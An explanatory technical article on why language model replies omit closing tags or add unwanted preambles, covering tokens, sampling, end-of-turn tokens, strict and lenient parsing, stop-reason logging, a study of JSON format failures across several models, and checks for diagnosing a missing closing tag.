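# Missing closing tags and unwanted preambles in language model output, and how prompt wording affects format compliance

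## How a language model starts, delimits and ends a reply

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one in a chat window, where a stray sentence or a missing bracket does no harm. When software sends the request and reads the reply, these small errors matter because the software has to locate the answer mechanically. Programmers therefore ask for the answer between *delimiters*, which mark where a piece of output begins or ends. A delimiter can be a tag, a brace in JSON (a common text format for structured data) or a code fence (the line of three backticks that opens or closes a code block in Markdown).

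Anthropic's *Use XML tags*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a typical request. The prompt quotes an email from John Smith to Jane Doe and asks for the sender, the topic and any deadline, each in its own pair of tags. Suppose a program needs only the deadline and asks for it in `<deadline></deadline>` tags. It might receive any of these replies:

| Reply | Text that the program receives |
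|---|---|
| Complete | `<deadline>August 15th</deadline>` |
| Unclosed | `<deadline>August 15th` |
| With a preamble | `Here is the deadline from the email: <deadline>August 15th</deadline>` |

The complete reply copies a line of the answer in Anthropic's guide; the faulty ones are invented examples. All of them give the right date, and a person would hardly notice the difference. A program that copies the text between the opening tag and the *closing tag*, which repeats the opening tag with a slash, gets the date from the complete reply and from the one with a *preamble* (text before the requested output), but not from the unclosed reply. A stricter program, which requires the first character to be an angle bracket, also rejects the reply with the preamble.

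### Tokens, probabilities and the draw

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The list of available tokens, called the vocabulary, usually comes from a compression procedure called byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the string `abcababc`. The most common pair, `ab`, is replaced with a new symbol, `d`, which shortens the string to `dcddc`. The most common pair is then `dc`, and replacing it with `e` leaves `ede`. Run on a large body of internet text, the procedure turns an alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. The most common words become single tokens, while rarer strings take several.

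At each step the model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores depend on everything so far, meaning the request and whatever part of the reply already exists. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of $v$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

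where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance after the opening tag: `August`, with a logit of 4, and `15`, with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, `August` has a probability of about 0.88. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.98, and doubling it lowers it to 0.73. Low temperatures favour the front-runner and high ones give the others a better chance.

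Sampling chooses the next token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one. Each token occupies a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the token whose stretch the dart hits is chosen. The same prompt can therefore produce a complete reply nine times and one without its closing tag the tenth time. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature goes to zero, always chooses the most probable token. This removes the randomness, but if the wrong token has the highest probability, greedy decoding will choose it every time.

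Small risks also add up over a long reply. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of all the implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3 percent, the chance that a 500-token reply contains no implausible tokens is about one in four million. Deployed systems therefore usually exclude these tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90 or 95 percent.

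The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new scores for the longer text, and repeats the loop. It never changes earlier tokens. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of such models, because an early error stays in the text on which all later tokens depend. If a reply begins with "Here is", for example, no later token can make it begin with a tag. A model can correct itself in later text, and *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) counts such corrections by searching for words like "wait" and "revisit". But a program that receives the reply gets both the error and the correction.

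Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token after another and cannot revise earlier ones. Text-diffusion models are an exception, because they work on a whole block of positions at once and can revise any of them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) follows one such model through a question whose prompt required the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step, the leading candidate for the answer was 9, which was wrong. Over the next three steps, the reasoning took shape later in the text and the answer changed to 8. However, early answers sometimes stopped changing before the reasoning had settled.

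### Where the assistant's turn begins and ends

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. The *chat template* creates this sequence by joining the messages and inserting markers that show who wrote each one. Most of these markers are *special tokens*. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a special token as a character string that the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, must never split or merge.

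Each model needs the template it was trained with. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, shows two chat models with incompatible templates even though both were trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five popular models, and no two match. One of the five models, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:".

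Before generation starts, the template normally adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face shows the same short chat with and without it. The marker makes a reply the natural continuation; without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. The marker also fixes where the reply starts. Unless the model writes separate reasoning first, the next token is the first thing the program receives, so the output starts cleanly if that token is `<` and with a preamble if it is `Here`.

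A template can't supply the end of the turn, because the length of the answer isn't known in advance, so the model has to produce the ending itself, as a token. This *end-of-turn token* (many papers write EOS, for "end of sequence") is in the vocabulary with all the others and gets a logit at every step. When Baptista and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a yes-or-no puzzle, the raw output was the word "Yes" followed by a special token for the end of the text. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) prove that drawing the next token is equivalent to first tossing a coin that ends the reply with probability $q$, the probability of the end-of-turn token, and then, if the reply continues, drawing from the remaining tokens. The coin toss is repeated after every token of the reply, including the last token of `August 15th`.

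Generation runs until the end token appears or the text reaches a maximum length, as Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*. Readers often can't tell from the text alone which of these happened, because software tends to remove the end token before anyone reads the reply. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) describes removing it when passing text between model families, which use different tokens to end a response.

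A model learns to stop in the right place. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) measured the probability of the end token around the point where a reference chest X-ray report finished. Versions of the system whose training left out the end token gave it little probability there, but the probability peaked clearly at that point when training included it.

### A closing tag is ordinary text

A model generates a closing tag such as `</deadline>` as a short run of ordinary tokens, even though the tag looks similar to an end-of-turn token. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of how such tags split. Laguna's developers wanted the tag that opens the model's reasoning to be a single special token, so they set its starting values to the average of those for the pieces it would otherwise have split into: `<th`, `ink` and `>`. A tag that a programmer makes up for one prompt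 remains split. Depending on the tokenizer, `</deadline>` may take about four tokens, and the model has to generate each one in turn.

Tags written as ordinary text can also be ambiguous. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) built a system in which a model copies out a text and wraps selected passages in plain-text tags. An angle bracket in the source text is the same token as the start of a tag, so they had to add a rule to tell the two apart. Many tokenizers also fuse a space with the character after it, so the same typed tag can reach the model as different tokens in different places. To handle this, they had to prepare two versions of each opening tag.

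Nothing in the generation loop checks whether a tag is still open. Hind and colleagues contrast this with a parser, a program that reads structured text and keeps a stack, which is a list of the markers not yet closed. A language model has no such list and must work out from the preceding text what remains open, which they expect to get harder as nested structures grow. They base this argument on design and don't measure how often models lose track. After `August 15th`, the first piece of the closing tag and the end-of-turn token are both possible next tokens. If the model samples the end-of-turn token, the reply ends with the tag still open.

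### Instruction tuning

The first and longest stage of training, on a huge body of text, produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Instruction tuning* is further training that makes the model answer requests. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) suggests telling the two kinds of model apart by typing in half a sentence. A base model may well finish the sentence, whereas an instruction-tuned model responds to it as a message.

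Models learn the chat format in this later training. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of the small model Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when the prompt used a chat template. Base models also respond unreliably to plain requests, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives them three worked examples before the real question, while the tuned models get only the question.

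Cheng and colleagues point out that such training teaches a model what to write, when to elaborate and when to stop. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) illustrates this with an adapter made of hand-written rules, whose scores are combined with those of a language model. One rule raises the probability of the end token. Others lower the scores of words such as "I" and "What", and of the character `<`. Nobody tunes current models this way, but the lower score for `<` suggests that habits suited to chat prose may work against a request for tags.

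Tuning makes the requested format likely but doesn't guarantee it. In its guide to "harmony", the format its open-weight gpt-oss models use, OpenAI (2025) warns that describing an output schema in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the schema. Guaranteeing the format requires constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a formal grammar or schema.

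### Hidden reasoning and the visible reply

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate both in the same token-by-token loop, and markers separate the reasoning from the reply. OpenAI's guide gives an example for the question "What is 2 + 2?". The output opens with a message on a channel named "analysis", containing a remark that the arithmetic is simple. A special token closes that message, and others open a new one on a channel named "final", which contains the reply, "2 + 2 = 4." The guide also prints this output as a list of 36 token numbers. Eight of them make up the visible reply, and the last of the 36 is the special token that ends the response.

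The user normally sees only the final channel. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the raw reasoning from end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the product's underlying instructions. Other model families also separate out the reasoning, but under different names. According to Hugging Face, Qwen models put it in a field called `reasoning_content` and Gemma models use `thinking`.

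Reasoning on its own channel is not a preamble, however long it is, but a program that reads the raw output without separating the channels will always find prose before the tag. (OpenAI's guide uses "preamble" more narrowly, for a visible message that tells the user which tools the model is about to call.) Štulc and Drchal also saw reasoning models use up their token budget or end the turn before closing their reasoning, which left the visible answer empty.

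### What breaks downstream

A program that cannot find the end of the payload, the part of the reply it needs, has only poor options. It can discard the reply and pay for another, or it can take everything from the opening tag to the end of the text. The second option works for `<deadline>August 15th` but would also include any closing remark the model had added. If the payload was a list of deadlines, the program cannot tell from the text whether the list is complete. A missing delimiter causes even more trouble in JSON, where a standard parser rejects the whole object if the final brace is missing, including all the fields that arrived intact.

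In research, a reply that ends without the required format usually scores zero. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* had models continue mathematical derivations and looked for a final answer in a prescribed box. It graded an attempt as incorrect if the model emitted its end token before writing a properly formatted box, regardless of what the derivation contained.

A medical study shows how far this can distort a result. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical model 434 case descriptions about mothers and children, arranged in 217 pairs, and required a diagnosis in JSON. On the first pass, the parser could not extract an acceptable answer in 94 cases. Most of these outputs were still in the reasoning when they neared the 3,000-token limit, so the fault was unfinished reasoning rather than a forgotten tag. In 75 of the 94, the reasoning had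 already stated a diagnosis.

The missing answers reversed the study's main comparison. The model got both cases of a pair right 45.2 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 53.5 percent when it answered directly, so reasoning seemed to do harm. Adewuyi and colleagues then had the model continue each failed output and give its answer in the required form, which raised the score with reasoning to 63.6 percent. Extracting the diagnosis from the unfinished text instead raised the score to only 59.4 percent, and the evaluator accepted just 41 of the 75 diagnoses found that way.

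## Defining a compliant reply and recording how replies fail

The number of format failures counted depends on the parser as well as the model. In Adewuyi and colleagues' medical study, for instance, most of the outputs that the parser rejected already stated a diagnosis. Similarly, an instruction to put a deadline in `<deadline>` tags doesn't specify whether a blank line before the tag is a fault or how to treat two pairs of tags. Anyone counting failures first needs a rule that covers such cases and that a program can apply to every reply.

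### A rule that a program can check

For the deadline request, a strict rule could have three conditions:

1. The reply contains exactly one opening tag and one closing tag, in that order.
2. Nothing except spaces and line breaks stands outside the pair.
3. The text inside is a month and a day, or the word "none".

One regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text, can check the first two conditions: `^\s*<deadline>([^<]+)</deadline>\s*$`. The part in round brackets captures the payload, which must be one or more characters other than `<`. That restriction is harmless for dates, but the pattern would reject program code or mathematics containing a "less than" sign. The third condition needs its own check, because `<deadline>next week</deadline>` also matches the pattern.

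*Saliency-R1* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images, separates wrapper and content in the same way. A reply earns half a point if it has exactly one well-formed reasoning block and exactly one well-formed answer block, with no nesting, truncation or duplication. It earns the other half if the answer block's content follows the task's rules. For one task, the content must include at least one object tag, and each object tag must have a closing tag.

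A strict rule can still allow some variations if it states them. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of computer-checkable mathematics, uses two reply formats. One is a single word, "aligned" or "misaligned", and the parser ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces. The other is a JSON object, which may be inside a complete code fence, but its capitalization must be correct. The parser also rejects duplicate keys and malformed JSON, and never infers a verdict from the explanation.

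Checking nested tags takes more than matching a pattern or counting tags. In `<email><deadline>August 15th</email></deadline>`, each tag opens and closes once, so counting tags doesn't reveal the error, which is that they close in the wrong order. *Building an Ensemble LLM Semantic Tagger for UN Security Council Resolutions* (2026) describes a simple check that keeps a stack of open tags, as a parser does. Every closing tag must match the most recent entry on the stack, and the stack must be empty at the end. Here, `</email>` arrives while `deadline` is the most recent entry, so the example fails the check at that tag.

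### Strict and lenient scoring

*Strict parsing* accepts only the exact format, while *lenient parsing* first removes or repairs the text around the payload. The table below applies both to ten invented replies to the deadline request. The strict parser uses the three conditions above; the lenient parser first discards code fences and any text before the opening tag or after the closing tag.

| Reply | Number | Strict | Lenient |
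|---|---|---|---|
| `<deadline>August 15th</deadline>` | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| `Here is the deadline: <deadline>August 15th</deadline>` | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| The complete reply inside a code fence | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| `<deadline>August 15th</deadline> Let me know if you need more.` | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| `<deadline>August 15th` | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| `<deadline>August 15th</date>` | 1 | Fail | Fail |
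| `<deadline>next week</deadline>` | 1 | Fail | Fail |

On the same replies, format compliance is 40 percent under the strict parser and 70 percent under the lenient one. An even more lenient parser could treat the end of the text as a closing tag, which would raise compliance to 80 percent. But it would also accept `<deadline>August 1` from a reply that a token limit cut off in the middle of the date. The program would then record a deadline two weeks too early, with no sign of an error.

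Reporting both scores goes back at least to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a reply entirely in JSON. For the loose score, the program checks the original reply and seven altered versions, made by removing the first line, the last line, Markdown's asterisks, or any combination of these. The reply passes if any version passes. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.89 percent of prompts under the strict score and 79.30 percent under the loose one. For the weaker PaLM 2 S, the figures were 43.07 and 46.95 percent. Zhou and colleagues warn that some bad replies pass under the loose score, since a reply that breaks a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. The loose score would also miss a good payload in the table above, because the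 preamble and the tags share a line, so removing the preamble removes the answer too.

The gap is much wider when a model makes the same formatting mistake every time. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,319 arithmetic word problems with a short handwritten prompt that asked for JSON. Gemma 2-9B and GPT-4o wrapped their JSON in code fences, so a strict parser accepted none of it. A fallback parser recovered correct answers to 88.4 percent of the problems from Gemma's replies and 95.7 percent from GPT-4o's.

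Lenient parsing can also lower measured accuracy by extracting the wrong text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) scored one saved set of replies to 1,319 problems with three extraction rules. Taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87 percent accuracy. Taking the last number anywhere in the reply gave 90.37 percent, partly because some replies continued after the marker. A looser rule that searched for phrases like "answer is" or an equals sign gave only 54.59 percent, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

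The choice of extraction rule can change a comparison as well as a score. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares ways of compressing a model's working memory. Its strict extraction rule found no answer in 227 to 266 test outputs, depending on the condition, while its flexible rule failed on at most one. One compression method had an advantage under strict scoring, but the size of that advantage depended on the rule. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) tested five reasoning models with five extraction rules and found that the choice of rule strongly affected scores.

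A low failure rate under lenient parsing is weak evidence that a model follows the format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) collected 27,280 short answers in several wrappers, including tags, and found only 91 of them, or 0.3 percent, unrecoverable. But when a reply didn't match its wrapper, the parser used the raw text instead. A reply with a missing closing tag would often have counted as recoverable, so the 0.3 percent can't be used to estimate how often models omit the tag.

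An evaluation also needs a rule for whether unreadable replies count in the denominator. Suppose a parser can read 80 of 100 replies, and 72 of those 80 are correct. Accuracy is 90 percent among the readable replies and 72 percent among all 100, and only the second figure describes what a user gets. *LeanReviewBench* includes unreadable replies in the denominator for accuracy but leaves them out of precision and recall, which measure the quality of the verdicts a model did give.

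Parsing rules tend to change once people see real replies. In a trial run for *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, some replies contained the probability field twice, so the study revised its rule to read the last one. It also reports the share of replies that parsed under the old rule. It retries each failed reply once and records a second failure as missing. It then checks whether its conclusions would hold if every missing answer had the least favourable value, which is a sensible precaution when failures may cluster on the hardest questions.

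A reply can follow the format perfectly and still be wrong. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) calls an error silent if the output parses but is wrong, and reports silent errors separately from refusals and from parse failures, after which a program can at least retry. When a small Qwen model turned customers' orders into structured data, a compact format that nearly always parsed produced silent errors in 10.3 percent of cases. A wordier format failed to parse more often but produced silent errors in only 4.5 percent.

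### What to log for each reply

A pass rate doesn't show why replies failed, so each reply needs its own record. The most important part of that record is the raw text, saved before any cleaning. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) found that an early version of his failure classifier checked for faults in the wrong order and labeled replies with preambles as general parse errors. Because he had saved the raw replies, he could correct the order and relabel them all without calling a model again.

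The *stop reason* is the field in an API response that records why generation ended. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The two invented replies below have the same visible text but need different remedies:

| Field | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | `<deadline>August 15th` | `<deadline>August 15th` |
| Stop reason | End of turn | Token limit |
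| Output tokens, including reasoning | 8 | 1,024 |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 1,016 |
| Preamble | No | No |
| Code fence | No | No |
| Missing closing tag | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong closing tag | No | No |
| Text after the closing tag | No | No |

In the first case, the model ended its turn before closing the tag. In the second, reasoning used most of a 1,024-token budget, and the reply reached the limit before the closing tag.

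The five faults need separate yes-or-no flags because one reply can have several of them. A model might write "Here is the deadline", open a code fence, write the tags correctly, close the fence and add a polite question. If the log records only one label per reply, such as "preamble", a prompt that removes the preamble will seem to have created a fence problem. A missing closing tag also differs from a wrong one, such as `</date>`, because a wrong tag is still an attempt to close the span. A sixth field should hold the result of the content check.

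Companies name stop reasons differently. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values. The most useful for plain text replies are `end_turn` for a reply that finished naturally, `max_tokens` for one that reached the requested limit, `stop_sequence` for one that reached a string chosen by the developer, and `refusal`. A separate value covers replies that fill the model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that checks only for error codes will try to parse it. In streaming mode, where the reply arrives piece by piece, the stop reason field is empty in the opening message and filled in a later one.

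OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a response with the status `incomplete` and a separate field for the reason. It also reports how many of the output tokens were used for reasoning, which was 1,024 of 1,186 in one example. OpenAI's sample code checks for the finish reason and any refusal before it uses the parsed reply. Teams that use several providers can store finish reasons under one field name. OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for software monitoring, calls this field `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` and gives "stop" and "length" as sample values.

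Token counts matter most when the reply is empty. Anthropic describes empty replies of two or three tokens with the stop reason `end_turn`, typically after the model receives a tool result. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may use its whole token budget before it writes any visible text. A parser gets an empty reply in both cases, but a higher token limit would help only in the second.

The token limit also belongs in the log. Luv Verma gave Qwen3-8B the arithmetic problems with limits from 8 to 1,024 new tokens and kept everything else fixed. At 8 tokens, every reply hit the limit and accuracy was 0.08 percent. At 256 tokens, 59.2 percent of replies hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55 percent. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2 percent hit the limit and accuracy was 93.18 percent. Verma recommends reporting the limit, the actual reply lengths, the share of replies that reached the limit, and the engine's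 stopping conditions. Without these details, readers can easily mistake an unclosed tag caused by a low limit for one caused by the prompt.

### A count of 3,997 attempts

Amit Verma's October 2026 study is a detailed example of this kind of record. Verma asked for JSON rather than tags and tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three versions of GPT-5.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Both companies have since released newer models.

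In each run, the model answered a general-knowledge or financial question in three steps. It identified the people, places or organisations in the question, listed facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, a formal description of the fields and their permitted values. The prompt contained the schema and the instruction "Return ONLY the JSON — no markdown code fences, no prose, no explanation." Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, then tested the reply. If the reply failed, the model received the error message and got up to three more tries.

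Across 3,997 attempts there were 1,126 failures, a rate of 28.2 percent. Verma's classifier gave each failure one label by going through a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Does the reply begin with a code fence?
2. Does it begin with at least 20 characters of prose before the JSON?
3. Does it repeat the schema instead of filling it in?

If all three answers were "no", the classifier used the error type Pydantic reported, or the most common type if there were several.

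| Label | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Required text pattern broken | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema repeated | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose preamble | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Parse error | 1 | 0.1% |

All nine preambles came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 20-character threshold could have hidden shorter ones. For example, "Here is the JSON:" followed by a blank line is 19 characters, so it would have been classified as a parse error. But the only parse error was an empty reply from Claude Sonnet 5 that had used 4,096 output tokens, the limit Verma had set. He suspects that the budget ran out before any visible text appeared, but he hadn't logged the stop reason and couldn't confirm it.

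An unfenced reply with a missing final brace would also have counted as a parse error, but the study found no missing final braces in either unfenced or fenced replies. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about unwanted text around the payload but almost none about missing closing delimiters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Code fences account for 681 failures, or 60 percent, but that share mostly reflects Haiku, which produced 640 of them; Claude Sonnet 5 produced the other 41. Haiku used a fence in all 475 of its first attempts, despite the explicit ban. It did so again in 165 of 475 second attempts, after the first error message, and in no later attempts. Without Haiku, the overall failure rate falls from 28.2 to 9.3 percent, and the share of attempts with a fence falls from 17 to about 1.5 percent.

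A failure rate alone is a poor guide because it doesn't show how a model fails. Among the other models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates, between 13.6 and 16.0 percent, but GPT-4o-mini mostly broke the required pattern for identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote fields that were too long, and GPT-4o mostly sent back the schema. In one pattern failure, a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, although the schema required a letter at the start. Better instructions about fences or preambles wouldn't have helped with any of these failures.

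Some failures depended heavily on the rule. Sonnet 4.6 tended to go slightly over the length limits, for instance writing 251 to 315 characters in a field that allowed 250. When Verma checked the same 178 stored replies against a schema with higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10.

### What the fences concealed

The classifier checked for fences first, so it recorded a fenced reply with a field that was too long only as a fence failure. Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced replies and checked the JSON again. Only 327 of them, or 48.0 percent, passed. Of the 354 that still failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a required field.

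Removing the fence alone made 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies compliant, but only 290 of Haiku's 640. Across all attempts, it would have reduced the failure rate from 28.2 to 20.0 percent. This figure is calculated from stored replies, and in a live system, accepting more first attempts would also change which retries take place.

The order of the questions also affected the feedback the model received. When a reply was fenced, Pydantic reported only that it couldn't read the JSON, so the error message never mentioned an overlong field inside. In all 24 Haiku runs that used up their tries, the field that was too long at the end had already been too long inside the fence in the first attempt.

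To test the classifier, Verma labelled 100 further failures by hand without seeing its labels, and agreed with it on 69. During development, when the screen had shown him the classifier's labels, he had agreed on 140 of 144, which suggests that seeing them had influenced him. The 69 percent agreement casts less doubt on the fence counts than on the length counts. He agreed with the classifier on 34 out of 40 fences but only 12 out of 30 length violations, which are hard to confirm by eye when a reply has 251 characters instead of 250. A separate search of all the failed replies for fences anywhere in the text found only one that the classifier hadn't labelled as a fence, and that reply opened with a preamble. However, Verma both designed the categories and did the labelling, and nobody else checked them.

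### The three prompts

Verma also tried two other prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5. The emphatic version began with "CRITICAL", listed each ban separately with "NOT" in capitals, and included a warning that the system would reject any reply that started with backticks or prose. The few-shot version kept the original wording and added two short examples, a correct one in bare JSON and an incorrect one in a code fence, with a sentence explaining the mistake.

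| Share of attempts with | Baseline | Emphatic | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| A length violation as the main label | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Any length violation, including inside fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |
| Any failure | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

The fence rates seem to favour the examples, but Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt works better. The baseline had 1,066 attempts, against 189 for the emphatic prompt and 176 for the few-shot one. He ran the two new prompts after the last baseline batch instead of alternating them with the baseline, and he didn't match the questions, so the differences could come from the questions or the time of collection. The figures also mix first attempts with retries, where the model has already seen an error message.

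He uses the comparison to warn that labels can mislead. Counting violations inside fences, the rate of length violations is about the same under the baseline and the few-shot prompt, at 37.8 and 36.9 percent. But the share of attempts labelled as length violations rises from 14.4 to 22.7 percent, which might suggest that the examples made the model more long-winded. The labelled share rises because the few-shot prompt produces fewer fences, which had kept the classifier from labelling many of the long fields under the baseline.

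### How certain is one failure rate?

A measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of replies. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the blind check Verma used the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of replies, its two ends are

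$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent. For 69 agreements out of 100, the interval runs from 59.4 to 77.2 percent. For the ten invented replies, of which four passed the strict parser, it runs from about 17 to 69 percent. Ten replies are enough to discover that a fault exists, but they give only a very rough idea of how common it is.

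Even when a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. If a model leaves out the closing tag in 1 percent of replies, the chance that 300 replies in a row all have it is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean replies are just about compatible with a true failure rate of 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 broken replies in every 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ replies without a failure is about $3/n$. With the slightly more cautious Wilson interval, the limit for 300 replies is 1.3 percent. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 clean replies.

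Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no fences in 502 attempts, which by the same rule suggests a true rate below about 0.6 percent. However, the rule assumes that attempts are independent, and Verma's aren't, because retries follow failures and some questions appear several times. For his main failure rates, he therefore repeatedly drew a random selection of questions and included all the attempts at each. This gives an interval of 26.3 to 30.1 percent for the overall rate of 28.2 percent. The interval covers only variation among the questions he used, which were the first ones in each dataset and not a random sample. Similarly, 300 clean replies to John Smith's email would be much weaker evidence about other people's emails than about his.

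## Diagnosing a missing closing tag

When a program receives `<deadline>August 15th`, the closing tag can be missing for at least five reasons, and in some of these cases the model did write the tag. The checks below start with the easiest. The first two use the stop reason, the third requires the raw output, and the last two require someone to read the replies.

| Check | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
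| 1. Did the token limit cut the reply? | The stop reason is the token limit, and the number of output tokens equals the limit. The text often breaks off in mid-sentence. |
| 2. Did a stop sequence remove the tag? | The stop reason is a stop sequence. The content is complete and ends exactly where the tag would begin. |
| 3. Did software lose the tag? | The tag is in the raw output but not in the text that reached the program. |
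| 4. Did the model end its turn early? | The stop reason is the end of the turn. The content is complete, and only the last tag is missing. |
| 5. Did the model lose count of nested markers? | The stop reason is the end of the turn. The markers don't pair up, or they close in the wrong order. |

### Token limits and stop sequences

How often replies reach the token limit depends on the model and the request. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models for Markdown documents, using 4,179 prompts and a limit of 7,168 tokens. GPT-4o never reached the limit and Claude Sonnet 4 reached it once, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it in 503 replies (12 percent). Gemini wrote two to three times as much as the others and sometimes repeated a single character until it reached the limit. In the main part of the test, it reached the limit in 26.1 percent of documents about Go code and 2.2 percent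 of those about shell scripts, so an overall average can hide a problem with one kind of request.

Most instruction-tuned models finish on their own when the token limit is generous. Cheng and colleagues let three such models write up to 4,000 tokens on four kinds of task. In ten of the twelve model-task combinations, no reply reached the limit, and in the other two at most 0.12 percent did. If a model often reaches such a limit when the payload is a single date, the likely cause is hidden reasoning or a repetition loop. A quick test is to rerun the failed prompts with a higher limit.

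A developer may set `</deadline>` as the stop sequence to prevent any text after the payload. The software commonly omits the matched string from the text it returns, so every successful reply lacks its closing tag. This consistency indicates that the stop sequence is the cause, since a model's own mistakes usually vary from one reply to the next. The program can add the tag back.

A stop sequence that also occurs inside the payload is harder to spot. If the stop sequence is a blank line, a two-paragraph payload loses its second paragraph as well as its closing tag. The first paragraph may look like a complete answer, so the developer can find the fault only by checking the stop reason.

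### Tags that software loses

Software can also damage a reply after the model has written it. In the simplest case, a web browser hides tags that it takes for HTML. Checking the raw string shows whether the closing tag is there.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) traced a more complicated case in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. They tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a coding agent on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. With their harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results, the model solved 42 percent of the tasks, compared with the 62 percent OpenAI had published. The logs contained calls to tools that didn't exist and calls with no arguments.

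A server splits the model's output at the special tokens and passes the reasoning, tool calls and answer to the harness as structured data. At a temperature of 1.0, the model occasionally left out or misplaced a special token. The server accepted the faulty output and passed on what looked like an ordinary tool call, with either its arguments missing or the text of a special token attached to the tool's name.

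In one run, the model tried to read lines 340 to 380 of a file in SymPy, a mathematics library. A stray special token became part of the tool's name, and the harness returned an invalid-name error. The error message didn't show the stray token, and the model's next reasoning step attributed the error to a wrong choice of name. The second attempt went out on the wrong channel and never ran. The model then searched the library instead of reading those lines.

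The damage also persisted across turns because the server rebuilt the conversation from the structured data each time. A special token that had turned into text came back as the different tokens for its ordinary characters. Gupta and colleagues first noticed the fault in the server's cache figures. Each request repeats the conversation so far, and the server normally reuses its earlier work on that part. In the affected runs, the reuse sometimes dropped to zero midway, a sign that the returning text no longer matched what the model had generated.

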